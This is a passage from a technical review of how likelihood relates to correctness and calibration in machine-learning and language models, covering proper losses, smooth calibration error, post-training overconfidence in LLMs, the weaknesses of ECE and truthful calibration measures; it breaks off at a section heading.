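Within most combinations of model, benchmark and decoding method, more likely outputs were more often correct. The correlation was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and depended far more on the benchmark and the model than on the decoding method. It tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate.

The clearest exception was IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like the format of its answer. The correlation was consistently negative for base models, which have had only pretraining, so their likelier outputs were less often correct. It was small and positive for models with further training. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have been trained on little instruction-following text, or may not separate likely text that obeys the instructions from likely text that breaks them. For example,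 a likely output can still ignore a request to write exactly three paragraphs.

The direction of these correlations is better established than their strength. For the main results, the researchers sorted outputs into ten equal groups by probability and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. Averaging removes most of the scatter. If accuracy rose evenly from 45 percent in the lowest group to 55 percent in the highest, the grouped correlation would be close to 1, but the correlation for individual outputs would be about 0.06. Rank correlations on individual outputs had the same pattern of signs but were less extreme.

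Output length doesn't seem to explain the result either. Long outputs have low probabilities and may also be wrong more often, but dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens barely changed the rank correlations.

#### Among answers to the same question

For each question, Zenn and Geiping also generated 32 answers at a low temperature and checked whether the more likely answers were more often right. The correlations were spread evenly around zero on five of the six benchmarks, and the average was positive only on MATH500. Questions that a model usually got right tended to have higher correlations, but with a lot of overlap.

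The correlation can be positive across a dataset but absent within individual questions if the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's answers to an easy question all have a log-probability near −20 and are right 90 percent of the time, while its answers to a hard question are near −60 and right 30 percent of the time. Across both questions, more probable answers are more often right, even if probability doesn't indicate which answers to either question are right. The output probability would then mostly measure how easy the question is for the model. The correlation within a question may also be weak because answers generated at a low temperature are all fairly probable, so their probabilities vary little.

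The finding matters in practice for majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is chosen. Giving more weight to more likely answers often did worse than counting all answers equally.

#### Across decoding settings

Changing a decoding setting to favor likelier outputs, for example by keeping the most probable of 32 samples instead of 8, almost always raised their probability. Accuracy rose in some combinations of model and benchmark and fell in about as many others. No other decoding method, even with its best settings, was consistently more accurate than ordinary sampling at a low temperature, and some produced likelier text that was less accurate.

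All of these tests limited outputs to 3,072 tokens, and the main ones were run with the models' extended reasoning switched off, so they don't show how output probability behaves in models that reason at length before answering. Veličković and colleagues' theorem about copying gives one reason for caution with long outputs, since a single wrong token can make an answer wrong while barely changing its average log-probability.

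### Which likelihood tracks which kind of correctness

| Likelihood | Kind of correctness | Compared across | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-text loss | Capabilities in general | Models with the same pretraining data | Equal loss reportedly goes with equal capabilities |
| General-text loss | Performance on one task | Models of different sizes, on 46 tasks | Smooth trend on 18 tasks |
| General-text loss | Accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks | 18 models from six families | Weak: mean rank correlation 0.36 |
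| Log-loss on expert solutions (rBridge) | Accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks | The same 18 models | Weak: mean rank correlation 0.33 |
| Answer probability in small models | Accuracy of larger models | 25 training corpora | At least as good as accuracy in very small models, worse near the target size |
| Renormalised answer probability in small models | Accuracy of larger models | 25 training corpora | Weak in very small models on some tasks, better near the target size |
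| Output probability | Whether the output is correct | Different questions in one dataset | Usually positive, but negative for base models on IFEval |
| Output probability | Whether the output is correct | Answers to the same question | Near zero on average, except on MATH500 |
| Output probability | Accuracy on a dataset | Decoding methods and settings | No consistent relation |

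## When training on log-likelihood produces calibrated models

True probabilities have the lowest expected log-loss, but a network never fully reaches them in training, because its architecture or data limits it or the run ends early. The network can still be well calibrated, since calibration requires much less than the right probability for every input. Its calibration depends on whether training has already made all the reductions in log-loss of one particular, easy kind.

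### When recalibration has nothing left to gain

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, for every strictly proper loss, a two-class model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing of its outputs lowers its expected loss.

To prove it, let $c$ be the frequency of the event among all the cases in which the model forecasts $v$. A function that replaces $v$ with $w$ changes the expected loss in this group from $L(v, c)$ to $L(w, c)$. Because the loss is strictly proper, $L(w, c)$ is lowest only at $w = c$. If the model is calibrated, $c = v$ in every group, so no replacement lowers the loss. If the model is miscalibrated, $c$ differs from $v$ in some groups, and replacing $v$ with $c$ there lowers the loss.

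A model can be far from the truth and have a high loss but still meet the condition, as long as relabelling its outputs wouldn't reduce that loss. Decision trees meet the condition when training has found the best numbers for their leaves, because relabelling a tree's outputs only changes those numbers.

### Smooth calibration error

Neural networks can't represent every post-processing function, since some of these functions jump wildly between neighbouring forecasts. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual adjustments, and they measure calibration in a matching way. The smooth calibration error of a model $f$ is

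$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The function $\eta$ takes values between −1 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1. It acts as a set of weights on the model's errors, and the measure uses the weights that expose the largest systematic error. For the forecaster who says 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.7, and correctly says 0.3 in the other half of cases, the smooth calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

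The limit on the slope matters when neighbouring forecasts have very different outcomes. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0.499 in half of all cases, where the event always happens, and 0.501 in the other half, where it never does. The average gap between each forecast and the frequency of the event at that forecast is 0.501. The smooth calibration error is only 0.0005, because $\eta$ can hardly change between 0.499 and 0.501. Moving every forecast by 0.001, to 0.5, would make the model perfectly calibrated, so the smooth calibration error better describes how far it is from calibration.

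Now let the gap be the largest reduction in squared loss from changing each forecast $f$ to $f + \eta(f)$, where $\eta$ again has a slope of at most 1. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{gap} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}$$

For the lower bound, pick any allowed $\eta$ and let $\beta$ be the expectation in the definition of smooth calibration error. Moving the forecasts by $\beta\eta$ changes the squared loss by $-2\beta^2 + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$, a reduction of at least $\beta^2$. For the upper bound, moving the forecasts by any $\eta$ reduces the loss by $2\,\mathbb{E}[(y - f)\eta] - \mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$, which is at most twice the smooth calibration error.

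For log-loss, the adjustment applies to the logit, $\ln(f/(1-f))$, and may move it by at most 4. The corresponding result is

$$\text{smCE} \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{gap}/2}$$

If no gradual adjustment of the logits can lower a model's log-loss by more than 0.005, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.05. This bound is loose because it scales with the square root of the possible reduction in log-loss. The forecaster who says 0.9 or 0.3 could reduce log-loss by 0.077, which gives a bound of 0.196, about twice the actual smooth calibration error.

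The theorem ties a trained network's calibration to whether gradually adjusting its outputs could still noticeably lower its loss, but it doesn't prove that training removes such gains. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that training often removes them in modern networks, because a few extra layers could make any gradual adjustment, and engineers would already have added those layers if doing so noticeably lowered the test loss. This argument is heuristic, and it applies only to models flexible enough to adjust their own outputs.

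### Logistic regression on two overlapping classes

Logistic regression isn't flexible enough to guarantee calibration. It computes the logit as a straight-line function of the inputs, and training minimises log-loss over all such functions. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular software library, described logistic regression's predictions as well calibrated by default because training minimises log-loss. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with a single input $x$. Half of all cases belong to class 0, with $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half belong to class 1, with $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 3.

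The true probability of class 1 is 0 when $x$ is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, and 1 above 1. A logistic curve can't match these steps. With unlimited data, the best fit has a logit of about $1.45x$, so its forecasts climb from 0.19 to 0.81 across the overlap, where they should all be 0.5.

| Model | Log-loss | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
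| Best logistic regression | 0.424 | 75% | 0.12 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% | 0 |
| Logistic regression, then ideal post-processing | 0.347 | 75% | 0 |

The constant forecast of 0.5 is a logistic regression with a slope of zero. Minimising log-loss therefore selects a miscalibrated model over this calibrated one, because the gain in refinement is larger than the loss in calibration. Temperature scaling can't correct the miscalibration, because dividing the logit by a number only changes the slope, which already minimises log-loss. Correcting it requires a function that flattens the middle of the curve and steepens the ends, which a linear logit can't do.

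### Rising log-loss and falling error

Deep networks are flexible enough to be calibrated, but in 2017 many were badly overconfident. Guo and colleagues found a reason in the training curves of a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), a planned cut in the learning rate lowered both the test error and the test log-loss. The test log-loss then rose for the rest of the run, while the test error kept falling, from 29 to 27 percent.

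This happens because, once the network's top answer is right for every training picture, raising its confidence by multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 always lowers the training log-loss. On new pictures, some top answers are wrong, and the same multiplication increases the loss on those mistakes.

The table shows the effect for a hypothetical two-class network that correctly classifies all its training examples and 80 percent of new ones. The logit gap is the difference between the two classes' logits, and for simplicity it is the same for every example.

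| Logit gap | Confidence | Training log-loss | Log-loss on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.818 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.600 |

If accuracy on new pictures rises to 82 percent while the gap grows from 1.39 to 4, the log-loss on those pictures still worsens from 0.500 to 0.738.

Guo and colleagues also found that ECE grew with the depth and width of a network, which fits this explanation, since larger networks can fit their training data more completely. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues didn't claim to show that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

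This failure is compatible with the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues, which concerns the expected loss on new data. A network that has memorised a small training set may have no easy way left to reduce its loss on that set, even though an easy change would greatly reduce its loss on new data. With a very large data set and few passes over it, training loss and test loss are nearly the same. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why later image classifiers and language models were often better calibrated. The underconfidence of some recent image models must have another explanation, such as training methods that discourage full certainty.

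### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping is a common way to deal with rising log-loss. It keeps the version of the network with the lowest loss on validation data. But part of that loss is calibration error that temperature scaling would remove anyway. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Post-Hoc Reversal* that early stopping can therefore pick the wrong version. They judged each version by its performance after temperature scaling, averaging the weights of several versions, or combining several networks into an ensemble.

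The rankings often reversed, especially when the training labels contained errors. On CIFAR-10 with about 40 percent of the labels wrong, a single network had its lowest test error around epoch 5, while an ensemble of weight-averaged networks had its lowest around epoch 60. The best temperature also rose as training continued, which shows that overconfidence was growing. On satellite images, choosing the version by its performance after all three corrections cut the final test error by more than 3 percentage points. Temperature scaling can't change the error rate, so that gain came from applying the averaging to better versions.

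Berta and colleagues explain the reversals by splitting the validation loss at every epoch into calibration and refinement terms. They estimate refinement as the loss that remains after temperature scaling. For a small residual network on CIFAR-10, the calibration term reached its minimum early and then grew while the refinement term was still falling. The total loss was lowest between the two terms' minima, so stopping there was too late for calibration and too early for refinement. They switched off weight decay in this illustration to exaggerate the effect.

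Since temperature scaling can correct calibration after training, they recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement term. They compared this rule with ordinary early stopping on three image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, with ten training runs for each combination. All the losses in the table are test losses after a final temperature scaling, so the two rules differ only in the epoch they select.

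| Network and data | Lowest validation log-loss | Lowest log-loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The improvement is about 3 percent on CIFAR-100, much larger than the variation between runs, and absent or negligible on SVHN. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 hardly changed, so the gain came from better probabilities. Choosing the epoch with the highest validation accuracy also beat ordinary early stopping on CIFAR-100, but by less, with losses of 1.001 and 0.791.

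Berta and colleagues also tested the rule on 196 tabular data sets, using boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. It helped on most data sets with at least 10,000 rows. The results on smaller ones were noisy, since even a single fitted temperature can overfit a small validation set.

Either the calibration term or the refinement term can reach its minimum first. In a mathematical model of logistic regression with many inputs, Berta and colleagues varied the strength of the regularisation (a penalty on large weights) instead of the number of epochs. As the penalty weakened, the calibration term reached its minimum first when most inputs were about equally informative, and the refinement term did when a few inputs carried most of the information. Choosing the penalty strength by refinement reduced the final loss in both cases, by up to 25 percent where the two minima were far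 apart.

### A guarantee for L2 regularisation

Guo and colleagues' observation about weight decay now has some theory behind it. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study training that minimises the average loss on a finite sample plus $\lambda$ times the squared size of the model. Suppose the family of models is closed under gradual post-processing, meaning that adjusting the outputs of one member always gives another member. With squared loss, the smooth calibration error on the training data is then at most

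$$\sqrt{\lambda + \text{optimisation error}}$$

where the optimisation error is how far training stopped above the lowest possible value of its objective. The argument is that of Błasiok and colleagues with a penalty added. If an adjustment could lower the loss by more than $\lambda$, it would be worth its cost in model size, and the minimiser would already include it.

The bound for new data has two more terms, one for the complexity of the model family and one for random variation in the sample. A larger $\lambda$ raises the original term and lowers the complexity term, so the best penalty is neither very weak nor very strong. In experiments with artificial data, calibration error followed the expected U-shaped curve as $\lambda$ increased. But with logistic models and an extremely strong penalty, it fell back towards zero, because the model predicted the overall frequency for every case.

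The guarantee applies to a setting very different from that of the networks engineers train. It covers only two classes, and its worked-out cases are kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples. The closure assumption holds for one common kernel with a single input variable but fails with several, where a weaker bound applies. The constants are large, so even in the favourable case, with the best choice of $\lambda$ and perfect optimisation, guaranteeing a smooth calibration error of 0.1 takes about 144 million training examples. The result supports the direction of weight decay's effect, but engineers can't use it to decide how much weight decay to apply.

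The single-input case does have a practical use, because recalibration is a problem of this kind. Its only input is the original model's output.

### Language models after pretraining

Pretraining a language model nearly meets the conditions under which log-loss should produce calibration. The model is flexible, the data set is huge, and training usually passes over most of it only once or a few times. Developers also watch the held-out loss, whereas people who train image classifiers often watch the error rate and keep training even as the held-out loss rises.

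The best-known early evidence is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites for the finding that post-training damages calibration even when accuracy improves. Post-training turns a pretrained "base" model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

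On a multiple-choice test, the probabilities of the answer letters give the model's confidence directly. Confidence is harder to measure for open-ended answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If the model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70 percent of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7.

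In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. The evaluations used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

This is surprising because pretraining scores only the next token, not the meaning of an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by extending the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues to whole texts. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on questions where it is right 60 percent of the time. On those questions, it could lower its log-loss by giving less probability to every wording of its most likely answer. This requires adjusting the probabilities of its first token, so the model needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up at each answer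 before it has written anything. When it has such an estimate, the adjustment is easy to learn, so pretraining should already have made it.

The researchers proved that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such gains. They have only partial arguments that pretraining finds all the easy ones, but they tested the prediction by training a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models to estimate the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The more accurately the add-on did this, the better calibrated the model was.

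### What post-training changes

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions in the usual chat format. The comparison used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
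| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in all six. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B has an ECE about equal to its error rate, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. (The paper describes its ECE and Brier score as covering all four options, but the values fit the top answer alone. Gemma 3 4B's Brier score of 0.416 would be impossible as an average over four options at that accuracy.)

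Most of the increase in calibration error comes from post-training itself. Without the chat format, the post-trained models' average ECE was 0.131 higher than the base models', and the format added another 0.027. The post-trained models were still worse calibrated than the base models under all three ways of asking them how confident they were. The models' reported confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the prompt presented the answer as their own rather than the user's.

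The change of objective probably causes the damage. If training rewards a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is the probability it gives to the right answer. This is the linear score, which is improper because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, still minimises log-loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both fairly well calibrated. The third version had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a proper loss, and it was much worse calibrated. This comparison covers only one family of models, but post-trained models in their other evaluations were also often miscalibrated and usually overconfident.

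Keeping log-loss as the objective during fine-tuning doesn't always preserve calibration. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small data set, which brings back the overfitting that Guo and colleagues described. But fine-tuning can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures, including two sizes of LLaVA-v1.5, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration improved on more data sets than it worsened on. These models had supervised fine-tuning, which may be why the result differs from those for chat models.

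Even base models can become miscalibrated when they reason at length. When Nakkiran and colleagues had them solve mathematics problems step by step, the models became underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 give many different wrong ones, the semantic confidence is 0.6, although the most common answer on such problems is almost always right. This fits the theory, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict at the first token which answer it will reach. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

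## Why the lowest calibration error can belong to a useless model

Replacing log-loss with expected calibration error (ECE) to fix a badly calibrated model can produce a useless one, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, because many uninformative models have an ECE of zero. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A constant forecast of 0.5 is likewise perfectly calibrated when the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) is one half.

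### Knowing more and scoring worse

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, consider a language model that answers half of its questions correctly. A second model, the confidence estimator, estimates the probability that each answer is right. The table compares four estimators, assuming unlimited data and no binning.

| Estimator | ECE | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Says 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones | 0 | 0 |
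| Says 0.75 for right answers and 0.25 for wrong ones | 0.25 | 0.288 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Says a random number between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.738 |

The second estimator separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so a user who trusts every answer rated above 0.5 never makes a mistake. It still has the worst ECE of the four, because its probabilities are too cautious. Log-loss ranks the estimators sensibly, and so does the score that Subramani and colleagues propose. Their score measures how good a user's decisions to trust or reject answers would be, averaged over all possible trust thresholds. The four estimators score 1, 0.94, 0.75 and 0.73 on it.

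With unlimited data, honest probabilities have an ECE of zero, but so do the base rate and any forecast that puts cases into groups and states each group's true frequency. A forecaster who has more information than the base rate provides can even get a worse ECE than the base rate if their probabilities are miscalibrated, as the second estimator does.

On a finite sample, honest forecasts can lose outright, even on average, which a proper score would rule out. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

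$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m}(c_i - a_i)\Bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\Bigl|\sum_{i}(c_i - a_i)\Bigr|$$

because errors in different bins can cancel only on the right-hand side. That side is the ECE of a model with the same top answers that always states its average confidence. On the ten photographs of cats and dogs, doing this would cut the ECE from 0.16 to 0.02. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove the same inequality for other calibration measures, including smooth calibration error. It holds for every possible sample.

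A constant forecast can have a much lower expected ECE than a forecast of the true probabilities. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 events and 15 bins on the forecast probability, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an expected ECE of about 0.038, purely by chance, while one who always says 0.5 has about 0.010. Log-loss is lower for the true probabilities, at 0.500 compared with 0.693 for the constant forecast.

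### Is infinite temperature the optimum?

Ashukha and colleagues argue that nobody can optimise ECE-like scores directly, because constant uniform predictions minimise them and an infinite temperature is therefore the global optimum. This is misleading for ECE as they define it. No finite temperature changes accuracy, but as the temperature rises, every confidence approaches $1/C$ for $C$ classes. For a model more accurate than chance,

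$$\text{ECE} \;\to\; \text{accuracy} - \frac{1}{C}$$

For a network that is right on 85 percent of images in 1,000 classes, that is 0.849, which is a terrible score. The ECE drops to zero only if the outputs are exactly uniform, so that there is no longer a top answer. The classes must also be equally common, and the software must break the tie without using any information about the input, for example by always choosing the first class. (The formula that Ashukha and colleagues print, with the probability of the true class in place of confidence, has the same limit.)

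The per-class version of calibration error behaves differently. Suppose a classifier with ten equally common classes gives its top answer a probability of 0.8 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. It is right 80 percent of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly.

| Temperature | Confidence | ECE | Per-class error, 15 bins | Per-class error, 10 bins | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
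| 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.940 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 1.275 |
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.663 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 2.058 |
| 20 | 0.117 | 0.683 | 0 | 0.137 | 2.179 |
| Limit at high temperature | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.140 | 2.303 |
| Exactly uniform outputs | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.303 |

With 15 bins, all the probabilities fall into the bin from 0.067 to 0.133 once the temperature exceeds about 11. The average prediction for each class is then 0.1, which matches the class's frequency, so the per-class error is zero. With ten bins, one bin ends exactly at 0.1. The top answer's probability is always above that edge and the others are always below it, so their errors never cancel. Bins that hold equal numbers of predictions also separate the top answers from the others.

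The claim is therefore right for per-class error on balanced classes, provided the bin edges are fixed and none is at $1/C$. It is wrong for top-label ECE, where a high temperature is one of the worst choices. In this example, ECE and log-loss are both lowest at a temperature of 1, so fitting only a temperature to minimise ECE would not produce uniform outputs. The danger comes from methods flexible enough to give every prediction the same confidence without changing any top answer.

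### A trivial method with the best ECE

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) introduces such a method, called mean replacement recalibration, to show how easily it could be mistaken for a good one. The method measures a model's accuracy on held-out data and assigns that number as the confidence of every prediction. It keeps the model's top answer and divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

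They tested the method on a pretrained Vision Transformer, fitting it and the alternatives on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and evaluating them on 40,000. Two of the alternatives were histogram binning, which replaces probabilities with the frequencies observed in each bin, and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
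| None | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 0.051 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 0.045 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

A paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would rank mean replacement first by a wide margin. But a user could no longer tell a safe prediction from a doubtful one, since all of them would have a confidence of about 0.85. Log-loss exposes the problem because the method also discards what the model knew about the other classes. The leftover 0.15 is divided among 999 classes, so the true class gets a probability of only 0.00015 whenever the top answer is wrong, and each mistake has a loss of 8.8. (The infinite losses arise because the two binning-type methods sometimes give the true class a probability of zero.)

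Chidambaram and Ge repeated the test with three other ImageNet networks and with one network on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mean replacement had the lowest ECE every time, at most 0.0034, but log-loss rose by at least a third compared with the uncorrected model, and in the worst case more than doubled. They point out that several influential calibration papers report only or mainly accuracy and ECE-type measures. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

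They recommend reporting a proper score, such as log-loss or the Brier score, alongside accuracy and calibration error. Ideally, the calibration error should be the calibration term of that score. A version of ECE with squared gaps is the calibration term of the Brier score, but ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, is not the calibration term of any proper score.

The proper score must also cover all the classes. Some researchers compute a Brier score from only the confidence and whether the top answer was right. With 1,000 classes, a model that is always wrong but never has a confidence above 0.0011 would get a nearly perfect score of about 0.000001 this way, although its Brier score over all the classes would be about 1.

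### ECE as a diagnostic

ECE is still useful. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a calibration method for ensembles, notes that a very high ECE indicates inaccurate uncertainty estimates. The constant forecaster is a problem only for someone who treats a low ECE as proof of quality. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) therefore reports ECE together with log-loss and the Brier score. Calibration also has a practical benefit that a total loss doesn't measure separately. If a model is fully calibrated, users can take its probabilities at face value, and no other way of using those outputs would lead to better decisions on average.

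Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, accept ECE as a diagnostic but think there is a better one. They argue that calibration measures should not be used to choose between models, because a miscalibrated model can be more useful than a calibrated one. In one of their comparisons on CIFAR-10, a recalibrated ResNet-20 had an ECE of 0.008 and an uncorrected RepVGG-A2 had 0.032. Yet the RepVGG-A2's log-loss was 9.2 percent of the loss from always stating the class frequencies, while the ResNet-20's was 10.1 percent. The RepVGG-A2 also had lower losses in all three decision problems they tested.

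For diagnosis, they recommend the calibration loss: the model's log-loss (or another proper score) minus the same score after recalibration with a function fitted on other data. This is how much a developer would gain by adding that correction. On one speech data set, the top-label ECE was only 0.018, but the log-loss was almost twice that of always stating the class frequencies, and recalibration removed 99.6 percent of the log-loss. For RepVGG-A2 on CIFAR-100, the ECE was higher, at 0.056, but recalibration reduced the log-loss by only 0.8 percent. The ECE was still 0.050 afterwards, so the model may have been nearly calibrated as a whole, or the correction may have been too simple to fix it, in which case the calibration loss would understate the miscalibration.

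*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction to compare recalibration methods across nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set. Post-processing can't lower the refinement term, so any fall in the total loss must come from better calibration, while destroying information raises the loss. On the Vision Transformer above, temperature scaling lowers the log-loss by 0.085, and mean replacement raises it by 0.793. The problem also affects methods people use. In the benchmark, binning methods ranked very well on ECE but did badly on the Brier score, and on several groups of data sets they were worse than no correction.

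The subtraction works for comparing corrections to the same model. It can't rank different models, because recalibration can't improve a model that always predicts the base rate, so that model has a calibration loss of zero.

### Calibration measures that don't reward misreporting

Other research tries to fix the calibration measure. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues call a measure truthful if forecasters minimise their expected error by reporting the probabilities they believe. They found that existing measures were far from truthful when forecasts are made one after another, and proposed one under which honest reporting is optimal up to a constant factor.

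Hartline and colleagues then found an exactly truthful measure for forecasts made all at once. It splits the forecasts $p_i$ into two bins at a random threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, and averages over all thresholds:

$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_{p_i < t}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_{p_i \ge t}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. To see why honesty is optimal, let $q_i$ be the true probabilities. If the outcomes are independent, the expected square in any bin $B$ is

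$$\Bigl(\sum_{i \in B}(p_i - q_i)\Bigr)^2 + \sum_{i \in B} q_i(1 - q_i)$$

The first part is zero for honest forecasts. The second part is chance variation, and its total over the bins does not depend on the forecasts. The usual binned error with squared gaps divides each square by the number of cases in the bin, so the chance part grows with the number of bins in use. A forecaster can reduce the chance part by making forecasts that all fall in the same bin.

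A truthful measure gives forecasters no reason to hide information, but it barely penalises those who have none. For calibrated forecasters, the expected ATB is the average squared error divided by $n$. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. With 1,000 cases, the expected ATB is 0.000241 for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities and 0.000250 for one who always says 0.5. Both values approach zero as the sample grows, as they must under any measure that gives every calibrated forecaster zero error in the limit. A truthful measure therefore still needs to be used alongside a proper score.

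Lu and colleagues extended the idea to many classes, where a forecaster can also cheat by changing the top answer. Suppose one class has a true probability of 0.5, another has 0.1, and eight more have 0.05 each. Naming the first class with confidence 0.5 adds 0.25 of chance variation per case. Naming the second with confidence barely above 0.1 adds only 0.09, although that answer is wrong 90 percent of the time. Adding the error rate to each figure gives 0.75 and 0.99, so the honest forecast scores better. In the full measure this extra term is divided by $n$, so it disappears in large samples.

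They also tested checkpoints of one small network trained on CIFAR-100. Increasing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relation between ordinary ECE and prediction quality, but did not reverse it for the truthful measures.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in large samples can be exactly truthful when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast. One of their examples has three equal blocks of events: coin flips, events that never happen and events that always happen. Suppose each block has 100 events and the coin lands heads 56 times. An honest forecaster says 0.5 for the first block, 0 for the second and 1 for the third, and has an ECE of 0.02. A strategic forecaster does the same, but keeps saying 0.5 for the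 first 12 events of the second block. Of the 112 events forecast at 0.5, 56 then happen, so the ECE is zero.

Near-truthful measures are still possible in this setting. Gokul and colleagues build one by subtracting an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error and adding a small amount of squared error, which is a proper score. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most slightly above the lowest achievable, and the ratio of the two approaches 1 very quickly as the number of forecasts grows.

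## Why gradient descent works poorly on binned calibration error

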